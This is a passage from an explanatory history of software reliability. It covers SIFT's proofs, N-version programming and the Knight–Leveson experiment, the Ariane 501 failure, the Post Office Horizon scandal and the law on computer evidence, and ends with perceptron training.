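Wensley and colleagues knew no satisfactory way to estimate the probability that a program contains a mistake. They therefore assumed in their reliability calculations that SIFT's software was correct, and set out to prove it mathematically.

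They planned to do this with a series of models, each more detailed than the one above. The top model only counted how many processors had failed, how many of those failures SIFT had detected, and how many it had dealt with. The next model represented processors that carried out tasks and voted on their inputs. By 1978 the team had proved that, in this second model, every working processor would produce the correct output for every critical task it ran, as long as the number of failures not yet dealt with stayed within a set limit.

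The proof so far covered only a model of the computer. The team still had to show that the real synchronization method, the Pascal program, its translation into machine code and the hardware all behaved as the model required. They had not decided how to tackle the last two steps, and they expected the work to be difficult in practice.

Whether SIFT had been proved correct therefore depended on whether "SIFT" meant the model, the program or the machine. The summary of the 1978 paper includes the phrase "a correctness statement has been proved", which a hurried reader could easily take to be about the machine. In July 1983, NASA's Langley centre, which had funded SIFT, sponsored a meeting in Atlanta on the role such proofs should have in validating a system. The meeting is summarized in NASA's *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985).

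Later work closed part of the gap. Moser, Melliar-Smith and Schwartz (1987) described machine-checked proofs that connected the reliability requirement to increasingly detailed specifications, down to conditions on individual Pascal procedures. They also proved some of the assumptions about SIFT used in the probability calculation. Another report on the research, *Investigation, Development, and Evaluation of Performance Proving for Fault-tolerant Computers*, also covered programs in machine-level code and hardware logic, but claimed only that the tools had verified SIFT "in part".

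The team had already defended its approach in the 1978 paper, which listed the missing steps and argued that testing could never establish such low failure rates. The formal specifications were also meant to force the designers to produce a well-structured system. These are good reasons to attempt even an incomplete proof, but they do not justify calling the aircraft computer proven, because a mistake in the translation or the hardware could make the real machine behave differently from the model.

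### A correct program and a list of faults

SIFT's design depended on fewer assumptions about faults than SAPO's or STAR's. Its designers treated a processor as either working or failed, and did not need to know how a failed one would behave. STAR's designers had to anticipate more, because the TARP could act on a fault only after it produced an invalid word or an unexpected report. SIFT's reliability calculation still assumed that processors failed independently and at a constant rate. It also counted a second failure as fatal if it happened during the short time SIFT took to reassign tasks, so SIFT's reliability depended on such failures being rare.

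None of these machines could outvote a mistake in its own program, and going back to a rollback point or switching to a spare unit would only repeat it. As De Florio puts it, tolerating the faults in one layer of a system gives no protection against faults that start in another. As a possible remedy, Wensley and colleagues mentioned having SIFT run several different programs for the same task.

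## Independently written programs that failed together

Copying a program copies its mistakes, so three computers that run the same program will give the same wrong answer. A programming mistake is there from the first day, unlike wear in a relay, but it may have no effect for years until a particular input triggers it.

Redundancy can therefore protect against programming mistakes only if the programs differ. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed two ways of using different programs for the same task.

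### Recovery blocks and N-version programming

Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, first published in 1975, wanted computers to cope with leftover design mistakes as well as occasional hardware malfunctions. In his method, the recovery block, the computer saves the values that a piece of program is about to change, runs the main routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the computer restores the saved values and runs a second routine that does the same job in a different way. If every routine fails the test, the block reports an error. STAR, by contrast, went back and reran the same program.

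Suppose a program has to sort a list of customers alphabetically. The main routine might use a fast, complicated method and the second a slow, simple one. The acceptance test could check that the names are in order, which is much less work than sorting them again. But a routine that lost a customer would pass. Counting the names would expose that mistake, but would not expose a routine that dropped one customer and listed another twice. A programmer has to devise a new test for every task, and the block can catch only the errors that its test detects.

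Going back also becomes harder when several programs exchange data. If one program returns to an earlier point, any program that has since used its results may have to go back too, and this can force others back in turn. Randell (2025) recalls in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* that the 1975 paper introduced this problem as the "domino effect".

Algirdas Avižienis, who had led the work on STAR, developed the second method with Liming Chen in the late 1970s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all on the same inputs and takes the majority answer. Avižienis explained that the vote is a general check for agreement, whereas an acceptance test has to be specific to each service. With a vote, nobody has to work out in advance what a good answer looks like. The drawback is that each program is checked only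 against other programs that may also be wrong, just as Lardner's human computers could check their figures only against each other's.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) lists several claims that people had made for the method. They had claimed that testers could run two versions on huge numbers of inputs and assume that matching answers were right, and that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One writer suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. Engineers were already using pairs of programs in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling around Gothenburg. Both had a safe fallback if the programs disagreed: the aircraft disconnected the system and used a backup procedure, and the railway turned its signals red.

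All these arguments assumed that separately written programs would rarely fail on the same input. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California at Irvine doubted this because they thought people solving a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places, even when they work alone. Earlier projects could not settle the question, because some had counted an answer as correct whenever two programs agreed.

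### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson chose a problem from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points that represent radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results according to further instructions. Researchers had used the problem before, so the worst ambiguities in the specification were already gone.

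Twenty-seven students, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. Their teachers told them not to discuss the work with one another, and answered questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. Each student had fifteen sample inputs with the right answers. A finished program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a common set might have led the students to fix the mistakes their programs shared.

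Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran all the versions on a million random inputs. For each input, a version had to produce 241 values, and the experimenters counted a failure if any value differed from that of a 28th program. This "gold program" had already run several million cases in an earlier experiment. The comparison could not detect a mistake common to all 28 programs, but detecting one would only have raised the number of shared failures.

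The individual programs were good. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. The average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But the failures overlapped:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Altogether, two or more versions failed on 1,255 inputs. Knight and Leveson calculated how many such inputs to expect by chance. If the versions fail independently with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>27</sub>, the chance that none fails on a given input is (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>27</sub>). Subtracting both this and the chance that exactly one fails from 1 gives the chance that two or more fail. With the observed failure rates, that comes to about 126 inputs in a million, with a standard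 deviation of about 11. The actual count was ten times as high, 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

The shared faults that the experimenters first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or a hint passed between programmers can't explain the result. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine also failed on all 323. By chance alone, the two would be expected to fail together on fewer than one input.

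The experimenters found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in pure mathematics, but a computer rounds its numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding changed the answer. More than one student also mishandled three points on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two lie either in the same direction, at an angle of 0 degrees, or in opposite directions, at 180 degrees. These students forgot the second case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

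Neither mistake came from the specification. Ordinary slips, such as typing *i* for *j* in a list of coordinates, tended to appear in only one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may be better at catching random slips than typical human misunderstandings, so the misunderstandings remain.

### The critics and the reply

Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming as they practised it. They regarded N-version programming as a rigorous process, with rules for isolating the teams and recording their communication, while Knight and Leveson had collected class assignments written in what Avižienis called a "casual programming process". The critics also thought the problem was too small, since its specification was six pages long and one student had met it in 327 lines.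 They considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for software on which lives depend.

They also had a rival result from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where six paid teams had written a flight-control program in six languages from a 64-page specification. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Later testing revealed five more faults, including one identical pair, and reading the code revealed another six, all unrelated.

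Knight and Leveson answered their critics in 1990, nearly five years after their first paper, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They said they had followed the published definition of the method and the procedure of earlier UCLA experiments. Their programs were also more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates. In one of these experiments, the average version had failed on 27 per cent of its inputs, although Knight and Leveson conceded that those inputs might have been chosen to be difficult.

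Their best answer was that the UCLA study had counted identical faults, while independence is a property of failures. Different mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input, as had happened repeatedly among the 27 versions. Nobody had tested the UCLA programs for coincident failures. They also argued that the long UCLA specification dictated many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

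Meanwhile, a group led by Dave Eckhardt of NASA, which included Kelly, had studied 20 versions written at four universities by a method close to the one the critics recommended. According to the reply, the group ran 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports the study.

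That leaves the critics little reason to treat failures as independent, but they have a stronger case for using several versions. In the reply's own figures, a vote among three of the 27 programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for an average single version. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the rate from 6,000 in a million to 200. These gains are useful but far smaller than independence would predict. For the 27 programs, independent failures would have brought the rate down to about one in a million.

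Knight and Leveson never claimed that the method was useless, though their advice varied in strength. In one copy of the 1986 paper, they suggest delaying its use in crucial systems until there is more evidence. The version they quoted in 1990 limits this advice to systems whose reliability analysis assumed independence, which is all their experiment supports. They also pointed out that almost nobody had compared the method with spending the same money on better testing or on proofs. All these experiments used students and fairly small programs, so the size of the gain in industrial software remained uncertain.

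### Hard inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, January 1985) explains why carefully separating programmers does not ensure that their programs fail independently. It treats each version as written by a programmer picked at random, and independently of the others, from a large population. Even so, the programs will usually fail together more often than they would by chance, because some inputs are harder than others, just as students who have never met may all get a hard exam question wrong.

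Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on half of those and none of the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5 per cent of all inputs. Both fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25 per cent of all inputs. That is a hundred times the rate expected if the two versions failed independently, which would be 0.5 per cent of 0.5 per cent, or 0.0025 per cent.

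Eckhardt and Lee generalized this. They wrote θ(*x*) for the proportion of programs in the population that fail on input *x*. The probability that one randomly chosen version fails is the average of θ(*x*) over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use. The probability that two versions both fail on the same input is the average of θ(*x*)², weighted the same way. If the versions failed independently, it would be the square of the average of θ(*x*). The difference is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. Randomly chosen versions therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which they considered unlikely in most applications.

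If a proportion θ of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three of them fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, the same formula that von Neumann used for three copies of a machine. The table applies it to a program for which 1 per cent of inputs are hard.

| Chance that a version fails on a hard input | One version fails on | Majority of three fails on | Prediction if failures were independent |
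|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% of inputs | 0.028% | 0.0003% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0075% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.648% | 0.0108% |

If each program has a 10 per cent chance of failing on an input, voting removes nearly three-quarters of the failures. At 50 per cent it makes no difference, and at 60 per cent it increases failures, because the programs that get the input right are usually in the minority. Adding more versions would then increase failures further. This can happen even when the average failure rate is low, because the failures may be concentrated on a few hard inputs.

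Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they made up distributions they thought plausible. In one, the average version failed on two of every 10,000 inputs, and no input caused more than a tenth of the versions to fail. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, but under their model it took seventeen.

The model describes averages over many possible choices of programmers, so two particular versions may fail together less often than the average, or never. A later extension, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, shows that designers can make simultaneous failures less likely by having teams use different methods, since the inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another. Knight and Leveson had similarly recommended studying common faults and designing against them,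 as hardware engineers did, instead of relying on chance to make the programs differ.

Cost has limited such experiments, because writing *N* versions costs about *N* times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to try the idea again now that language models can write programs cheaply.

### How long a test would take

If engineers can't assume that versions fail independently, they can instead test the complete system and measure how often it fails. This works for ordinary software, but Butler and Finelli (1991) showed in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that it would take far too long for airliner software that has to meet a requirement like SIFT's.

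Their example is a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is then about ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait about 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure is too little evidence for a reliable estimate.

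Testers normally correct mistakes as they find them, so a program improves during testing. Reliability growth models use the record of past failures to estimate how reliable the corrected program is. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which successive corrections had reduced a program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.08 per cent. If the trend continued, and the program handled only one input a minute in use, testers would have to remove about 17 mistakes to reach one failure in a billion hours. The last mistake would appear only about once in 22 billion inputs, so finding it would take 42 years even if the tests ran a thousand times faster than normal use.

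N-version programming had seemed to offer a way round this. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs, a rate that testers can measure. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

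The testers would therefore need to show by experiment that the versions fail independently, or nearly enough for the calculation to hold. But for the whole system to fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair of versions must fail together less often than that, and measuring such a rare event takes as long as testing the whole system.

Butler and Finelli argued that statistical testing cannot establish that software meets the reliability requirement. Software could still be that reliable, since a program with no mistakes will never fail because of one, however little it has been tested. The SIFT team had turned to mathematical proof because of this same limit on testing.

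### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. It carried four scientific satellites, worth more than 500 million dollars according to Furniss in Flight International. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the two units that measured the rocket's position and movement. One was active and the other was a running spare, ready to take over at once. Both had identical hardware and software.

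The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 4 had needed this in case the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, but Ariane 5 did not. The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large.

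The spare unit detected the error and shut itself down. The active unit did the same in the next cycle, 72 milliseconds later, and then sent a diagnostic pattern that the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

Engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that later overflowed, because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, and because they wanted to keep the unit's processor below 80 per cent of its capacity. Their assumption about the variable that overflowed was wrong for Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody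 tested the unit with it. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the problem.

A second team writing its own software might have protected the conversion and saved the rocket. This is far from certain, because both teams would have worked from a specification that didn't include the rocket's trajectory. The same specification required a unit to stop its processor after any such error, and the supplier had followed that requirement.

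Shutting down made sense if the error came from a random hardware fault, since the other unit would then probably be healthy. The Inquiry Board found that the Ariane programme habitually considered only such faults. In this case, the rule switched off two physically sound units that could have kept sending their best estimates.

The board thought the rule reflected a general assumption that software is correct until shown to be at fault, and it had reason to believe that other parts of the Ariane 5 software relied on the same assumption. It recommended that engineers instead presume software "to be faulty" until the best accepted methods can demonstrate that it is correct. It also recommended that they identify all software whose failure could endanger a mission and plan backups that would still work if that software was wrong.

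## The Post Office Horizon system and the legal presumption that computers work

In 1996 the Ariane board told engineers to presume software faulty until they could show it was correct. A year later the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended a change that led criminal courts there to presume computers worked. The change took effect in 2000, just as the Post Office was starting to use evidence from Horizon, its new accounting system, to prosecute the people who ran its branches.

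### Section 69 and its repeal

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 set conditions for using a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact (reprinted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). Whoever relied on the document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking it inaccurate because somebody had used the computer improperly. They also had to show that the computer had been "operating properly" at all material times, or that any fault could not have affected the document's accuracy.

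The Law Commission recommended repealing the section without replacing it. It thought the conditions had become hard to meet as computers grew more complex and worked in networks. According to the lawyer Paul Marshall, whose criticism appears in Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, it also made the "colossal" mistake of assuming that most computer errors are obvious to the operator or result from what the operator typed in. That assumption is reasonable for crashes and mistyped prices, but it leaves out silent errors caused by bugs, which programmers had struggled with since Wilkes's time.

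Parliament repealed section 69 in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. From 2000 the courts relied instead on a presumption in the common law, which comes from judges' decisions, that a computer had been working correctly at the relevant time unless there was evidence to the contrary. Judges had long assumed the same about mechanical instruments. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) repeats an account in which the rule arose to stop speeding drivers from easily contesting early radar detectors. A radar detector takes one kind of measurement, which a technician can test against a car moving at a known speed, but an accounting system performs many different operations, and testing one reveals little about the others.

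Suppose a shop prosecutes a cashier because the till's records show £500 more than the drawer contained. Section 69 required the shop to show that the till was working properly before the court could accept the records. The presumption lets the court assume the till was working unless the cashier can show that it may have been faulty, in which case the shop has to prove that it was working. The prosecution must still prove the theft, but the cashier has to find evidence that the till may have been faulty, usually without seeing its software or fault reports.

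### How Horizon kept a branch's accounts

The technology company Fujitsu supplied Horizon to the Post Office, which introduced it in 1999. Self-employed contractors called subpostmasters ran most of the branches, often inside a shop. When a clerk sold stamps or paid out a pension, Horizon recorded the transaction and updated the amount of cash and stock the branch should have. The subpostmaster regularly counted the actual cash and stock. If the cash came to less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

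Counting the notes in the safe was a useful check because the notes did not depend on Horizon. But a difference between the count and Horizon's figure did not show which was wrong, just as a mismatch between two sets of relays does not show which set has failed. The Post Office generally assumed that Horizon was right.

### One transfer counted twice

Horizon's bugs became known in detail during a High Court case in 2019. The judge listed them, with the years they occurred, in *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019). The first caused a mismatch between receipts and payments in Horizon Online, the later version of the system, mostly between August and October 2010. The second, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, shows how an ordinary transaction could produce a false shortfall.

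In the older version of Horizon, each terminal in a branch kept its own copy of the branch's records and sent new entries to the others. A fault in the underlying software sometimes interrupted this copying. Larger branches kept separate accounts for different tills, and moving cash between them took two entries, one to send it and one to accept it. If a terminal did not receive the acceptance, it still showed the transfer as waiting, so a clerk could accept it again. The table shows such a transfer of £2,000, with invented amounts.

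| Step | Till A in Horizon | Till B in Horizon | Cash Horizon expects in the branch | Cash actually there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | £5,000 | £1,000 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Till A sends £2,000 | £3,000 | £1,000 | £6,000, including £2,000 in transit | £6,000 |
| A clerk accepts it for till B | £3,000 | £3,000 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| A clerk accepts it again at another terminal | £3,000 | £5,000 | £8,000 | £6,000 |

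Nobody has taken any money, but Horizon now shows the branch £2,000 short. If the subpostmaster pays in £2,000 of her own money, the cash matches Horizon's figure and the check passes, even though the figure is still wrong.

A parity digit would not have helped, because both acceptances were valid entries and were stored correctly. A second adder would not have helped either, because the additions were right. STAR's designers had guarded against a similar danger, which arose when their computer reran part of a program.

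Counting the cash again could not settle the matter either. An auditor sent by the Post Office would find £6,000 in the safe, compare it with the same £8,000 in Horizon, and report the same shortfall. The second count would confirm that the subpostmaster had counted correctly, but both comparisons relied on the same wrong figure. Fujitsu also kept audit copies of the branch's data, which could show whether somebody had altered an entry later, but an exact copy would include any duplicate entry in the original data.

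Someone could have found the error by comparing the transfers sent with those accepted, but they would have needed the detailed records, some knowledge of how the terminals exchanged data, and a reason to suspect Horizon.

### The people who noticed

Telephone customers had been good at detecting errors because they knew whom they were trying to call. An honest subpostmaster similarly knew that she had not taken the missing money. But unlike a caller who reached a wrong number, she risked being accused of dishonesty, because the shortfall she reported was evidence against her.

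The Post Office brought private prosecutions, so no independent body decided whether to prosecute. Solicitors Journal reports that more than 700 subpostmasters were convicted between 2000 and 2015. According to the same article, evidence to the later public inquiry showed that the Post Office knew of bugs a subpostmaster could not have seen and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. The defendants therefore lacked the evidence they needed to challenge the presumption. The Post Office had also supported the change in the law when the Law Commission consulted on it.

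In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters with unexplained shortfalls, and in September subpostmasters formed a campaign group. The Post Office later hired the forensic investigation firm Second Sight, but dismissed it in 2015. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the subpostmasters in court.

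### The judgment, the appeals and the Act

A group action by 555 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, exposed the bugs in court. On 16 December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that Horizon had contained bugs, errors and defects that could make a branch's accounts wrong. He found that the older version had not been remotely robust, and that the early form of Horizon Online was better but still had many faults. In *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) concluded from the outcome that a party needs a realistic case, with carefully considered evidence from witnesses and experts.

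The judgment was in a civil case, so it did not overturn any convictions. On 23 April 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled on a group of criminal cases headed by that of Jo Hamilton, a former subpostmaster. It quashed her conviction and many others, holding that the prosecutions had been an abuse of the court's process because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon in cases that depended on Horizon's figures.

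Individual appeals were slow, and many subpostmasters did not want to go back to court. In May 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed convictions as a group. In *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*, Flinders puts the number of convictions the Act was meant to overturn at about 900 and quotes a minister who said that it followed more than 100 successful appeals. The 900 figure is higher than the 700 in Solicitors Journal partly because the Post Office was not the only prosecutor.

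A public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, concentrating on how the accusations had affected the subpostmasters and their families. By 30 September 2026 the Horizon compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

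Some cases predate Horizon. In the 1990s some branches did their accounts with Capture, a program that came on floppy disks and ran on separate computers. In 2024 forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that it had caused shortfalls. One user, Patricia Owen, denied stealing £6,000, but in 1998 Canterbury Crown Court gave her a suspended prison sentence. She died in 2003. The body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice sent her case to the Court of Appeal in October 2025, and in March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

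### Should courts presume that a computer worked?

Supporters of the presumption argue mainly that prosecutors could face long delays if they had to prove that every device worked. Almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, as the previous government argued in April 2024. A motorist with no real reason to doubt a speed camera could demand a technical report in the hope that the prosecution would give up. Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist who opposes the presumption, accepts in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that it speeds up cases and spares courts a technical examination.

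If section 69 were restored unchanged, it would also cover far more than intended. The Ministry of Justice notes that a court could now apply the 1984 wording to text messages, emails and social media posts as well as to complex accounting software.

These are good reasons to spare courts a technical inquiry in every case, but weaker reasons to presume that a computer was right when its output is the main evidence of a crime. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, responded to the argument about cost by asking how the law can leave computer evidence unquestioned if it is so pervasive (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*).

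A computer system can be right almost all the time and still cause a large proportion of the shortfalls it reports, and that proportion is what matters in court. Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts and Horizon gets 9,990 of them right, but a bug creates a false shortfall in each of the remaining ten. Suppose also that dishonest staff have taken money from ten other branches. Horizon has been right 99.9 per cent of the time, but a prosecutor sees only the twenty branches with a shortfall, and half of those have lost nothing.

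The presumption can be rebutted, but the strongest objection to it, published in Computer Weekly, is that the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the computer system. Hamilton thinks the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working, rather than the accused having to prove that it wasn't.

It is less clear how far the presumption itself caused the wrongful convictions. Solicitors Journal calls the 1999 change "fatal" for the subpostmasters, while Boing Boing reports that nobody seems to have invoked the rule in the Horizon cases, though it could have influenced them anyway. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that no change to the presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. But the presumption and these failures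 reinforced each other. A prosecutor who has to show that a system works must ask somebody about its faults, and under the presumption the Post Office could avoid the subject until a defendant raised it.

Owen's case suggests that the old rule was not enough either, because section 69 was still in force when the court convicted her. Its test was also poorly suited to programming mistakes. A witness could honestly say that a computer had been operating properly, meaning it had not broken down, even if its program had added a transfer twice. A defendant needs the system's records and fault reports at least as much as a rule about the burden of proof.

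### Reform since 2025

On 21 January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a twelve-week call for evidence on the presumption. The ministry asked whether the rule was fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut, and what other countries did. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely records, such as messages and photographs. It would also exclude breathalyser readings and reports of what is on a phone, which removes many of the routine cases that worry prosecutors. The distinction is not entirely clear, since a breathalyser also uses software to turn a sensor's signal into a number.

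The ministry promised a summary of the responses "in due course". Campaigners in the House of Lords then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69, as Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. She withdrew it after the minister, Baroness Levitt, suggested there might be another way forward.

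Her second attempt, on 10 March, was more flexible. It would have abolished the presumption and let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would have met much of the objection about cost, because an undisputed text message would have needed no technical proof. Rules of court would have had to give the other side a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence.

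Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, supported the amendment with examples from a letter Levitt had sent him. In France, a party must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. German courts require systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. Arbuthnot remarked that criminal justice still functioned in these countries.

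After meeting Levitt, he believed that she wanted to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, rather than through legislation. He was prepared to accept this, but told the House that it would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. Another campaigner, Lord Beamish, thought the government had put the subject in the "too hard to deal with" category. Hansard reports that Kidron asked how defendants could make their case under the new procedure without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence. Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, and the bill became law on 8 May 2026. New rules could give defendants better opportunities to challenge computer evidence, but courts would still start by assuming that the computer had worked.

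### Evidence from learned systems

The ministry's proposals cover learned systems, because its definition of evidence generated by software includes artificial intelligence and algorithms. But section 69 and the presumption both concern whether the computer was operating properly, which reveals little about such a system. A face-comparison program can be operating properly and still match a photograph to the wrong person. A court would also need to know how often the program makes that mistake, and whether blurred photographs like the one in the case make it more likely.

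In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), legal researchers at Northumbria and Leicester, considered both section 69 and the presumption outdated. They wrote that many parts of the criminal justice system are adopting machine-learning models whose results are only probabilities, and that lawyers are using these results as evidence. In their view, this goes well beyond using computers to keep records and produce documents.

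To address the same problem, American rule-makers have proposed treating a machine's output like an expert's opinion. Under a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, a party that offered such output without an expert witness would have to show that the output helped the court, rested on sufficient data, and came from reliable methods applied reliably to the facts. Simple instruments such as thermometers would be exempt. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) describes several objections. Some critics feared that the rule would obstruct routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and others that only wealthy parties could afford the experts. The rule would also apply only if a party admitted that its evidence came from a machine, so it would not help a court deal with a disputed deepfake. In June 2026 the committee responsible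 sent the proposal back for revision.

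## A learned cheque reader that declines doubtful cases

Horizon's false shortfalls came from bugs that a programmer could have found and corrected. A learned system also makes errors that fixing bugs would not remove. Engineers use some of its errors to train it, estimate how many more it will make in use, and decide in advance what it should do when it is likely to be wrong. An early commercial system of this kind began reading the amounts on American bank cheques in 1996 and passed the doubtful ones to people.

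### Correcting a perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, first described the perceptron in 1957. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) presented it as a simplified model of the brain. A perceptron is a network of units that send signals to one another. In a simple version, sensory units respond to an image and pass signals to association units, which switch on if they receive enough signals. A response unit adds up the signals from the association units and gives the answer. Each connection to the response unit has a weight, which determines how much its signal counts.

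An experimenter or a control mechanism adjusts the weights by a fixed rule. In one of Rosenblatt's schemes, the adjustment depended on the error, which he defined as the difference between the obtained and desired responses.

Suppose a perceptron has to distinguish a handwritten 7 from a 1, and has only three association units, A, B and C. (Real perceptrons had many more, often connected at random.) The response unit adds up the weights of the association units that are on. If the total is above zero, it outputs 1, meaning "seven". Otherwise it outputs 0, meaning "one".

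An image of a 7 switches on A and C, whose weights are 0.3 and −0.6. The total is −0.3, so the output is 0, although the desired output is 1. The desired output minus the obtained output is 1. The rule multiplies this difference by a step size, here 0.2, and adds the result to the weight of every unit that was on. A's weight rises to 0.5 and C's to −0.4, while B's stays the same because B was off. The total for the same image is now 0.1, so the perceptron reads it correctly. In the table, training continues with an image of a 1 that switches on B and C.

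| Image | Units on | Weights of A, B and C | Total | Obtained | Desired | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A, C | 0.3, 0.5, −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.4 |
| 1 | B, C | 0.5, 0.5, −0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.3, −0.6 |
| 7 | A, C | 0.5, 0.3, −0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7, 0.3, −0.4 |
| 1 | B, C | 0.7, 0.3, −0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | no change |
| 7 | A, C | 0.7, 0.3, −0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | no change |

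The first correction made the machine misread the 1, which the original weights would have got right, and the second made it misread the 7 again. After the third, it read both correctly. Rosenblatt proved that corrections of this kind will eventually find a set of weights that gets every example right if one exists, but for many problems none does.

### Backpropagation

The rule needs a desired response for every unit whose incoming connections it corrects. The experimenter knows the correct output for the response unit, but not for an association unit in the middle of the network. Rosenblatt sketched a procedure that began with the errors at the response units and worked back towards the sensory units, but its changes were partly random.

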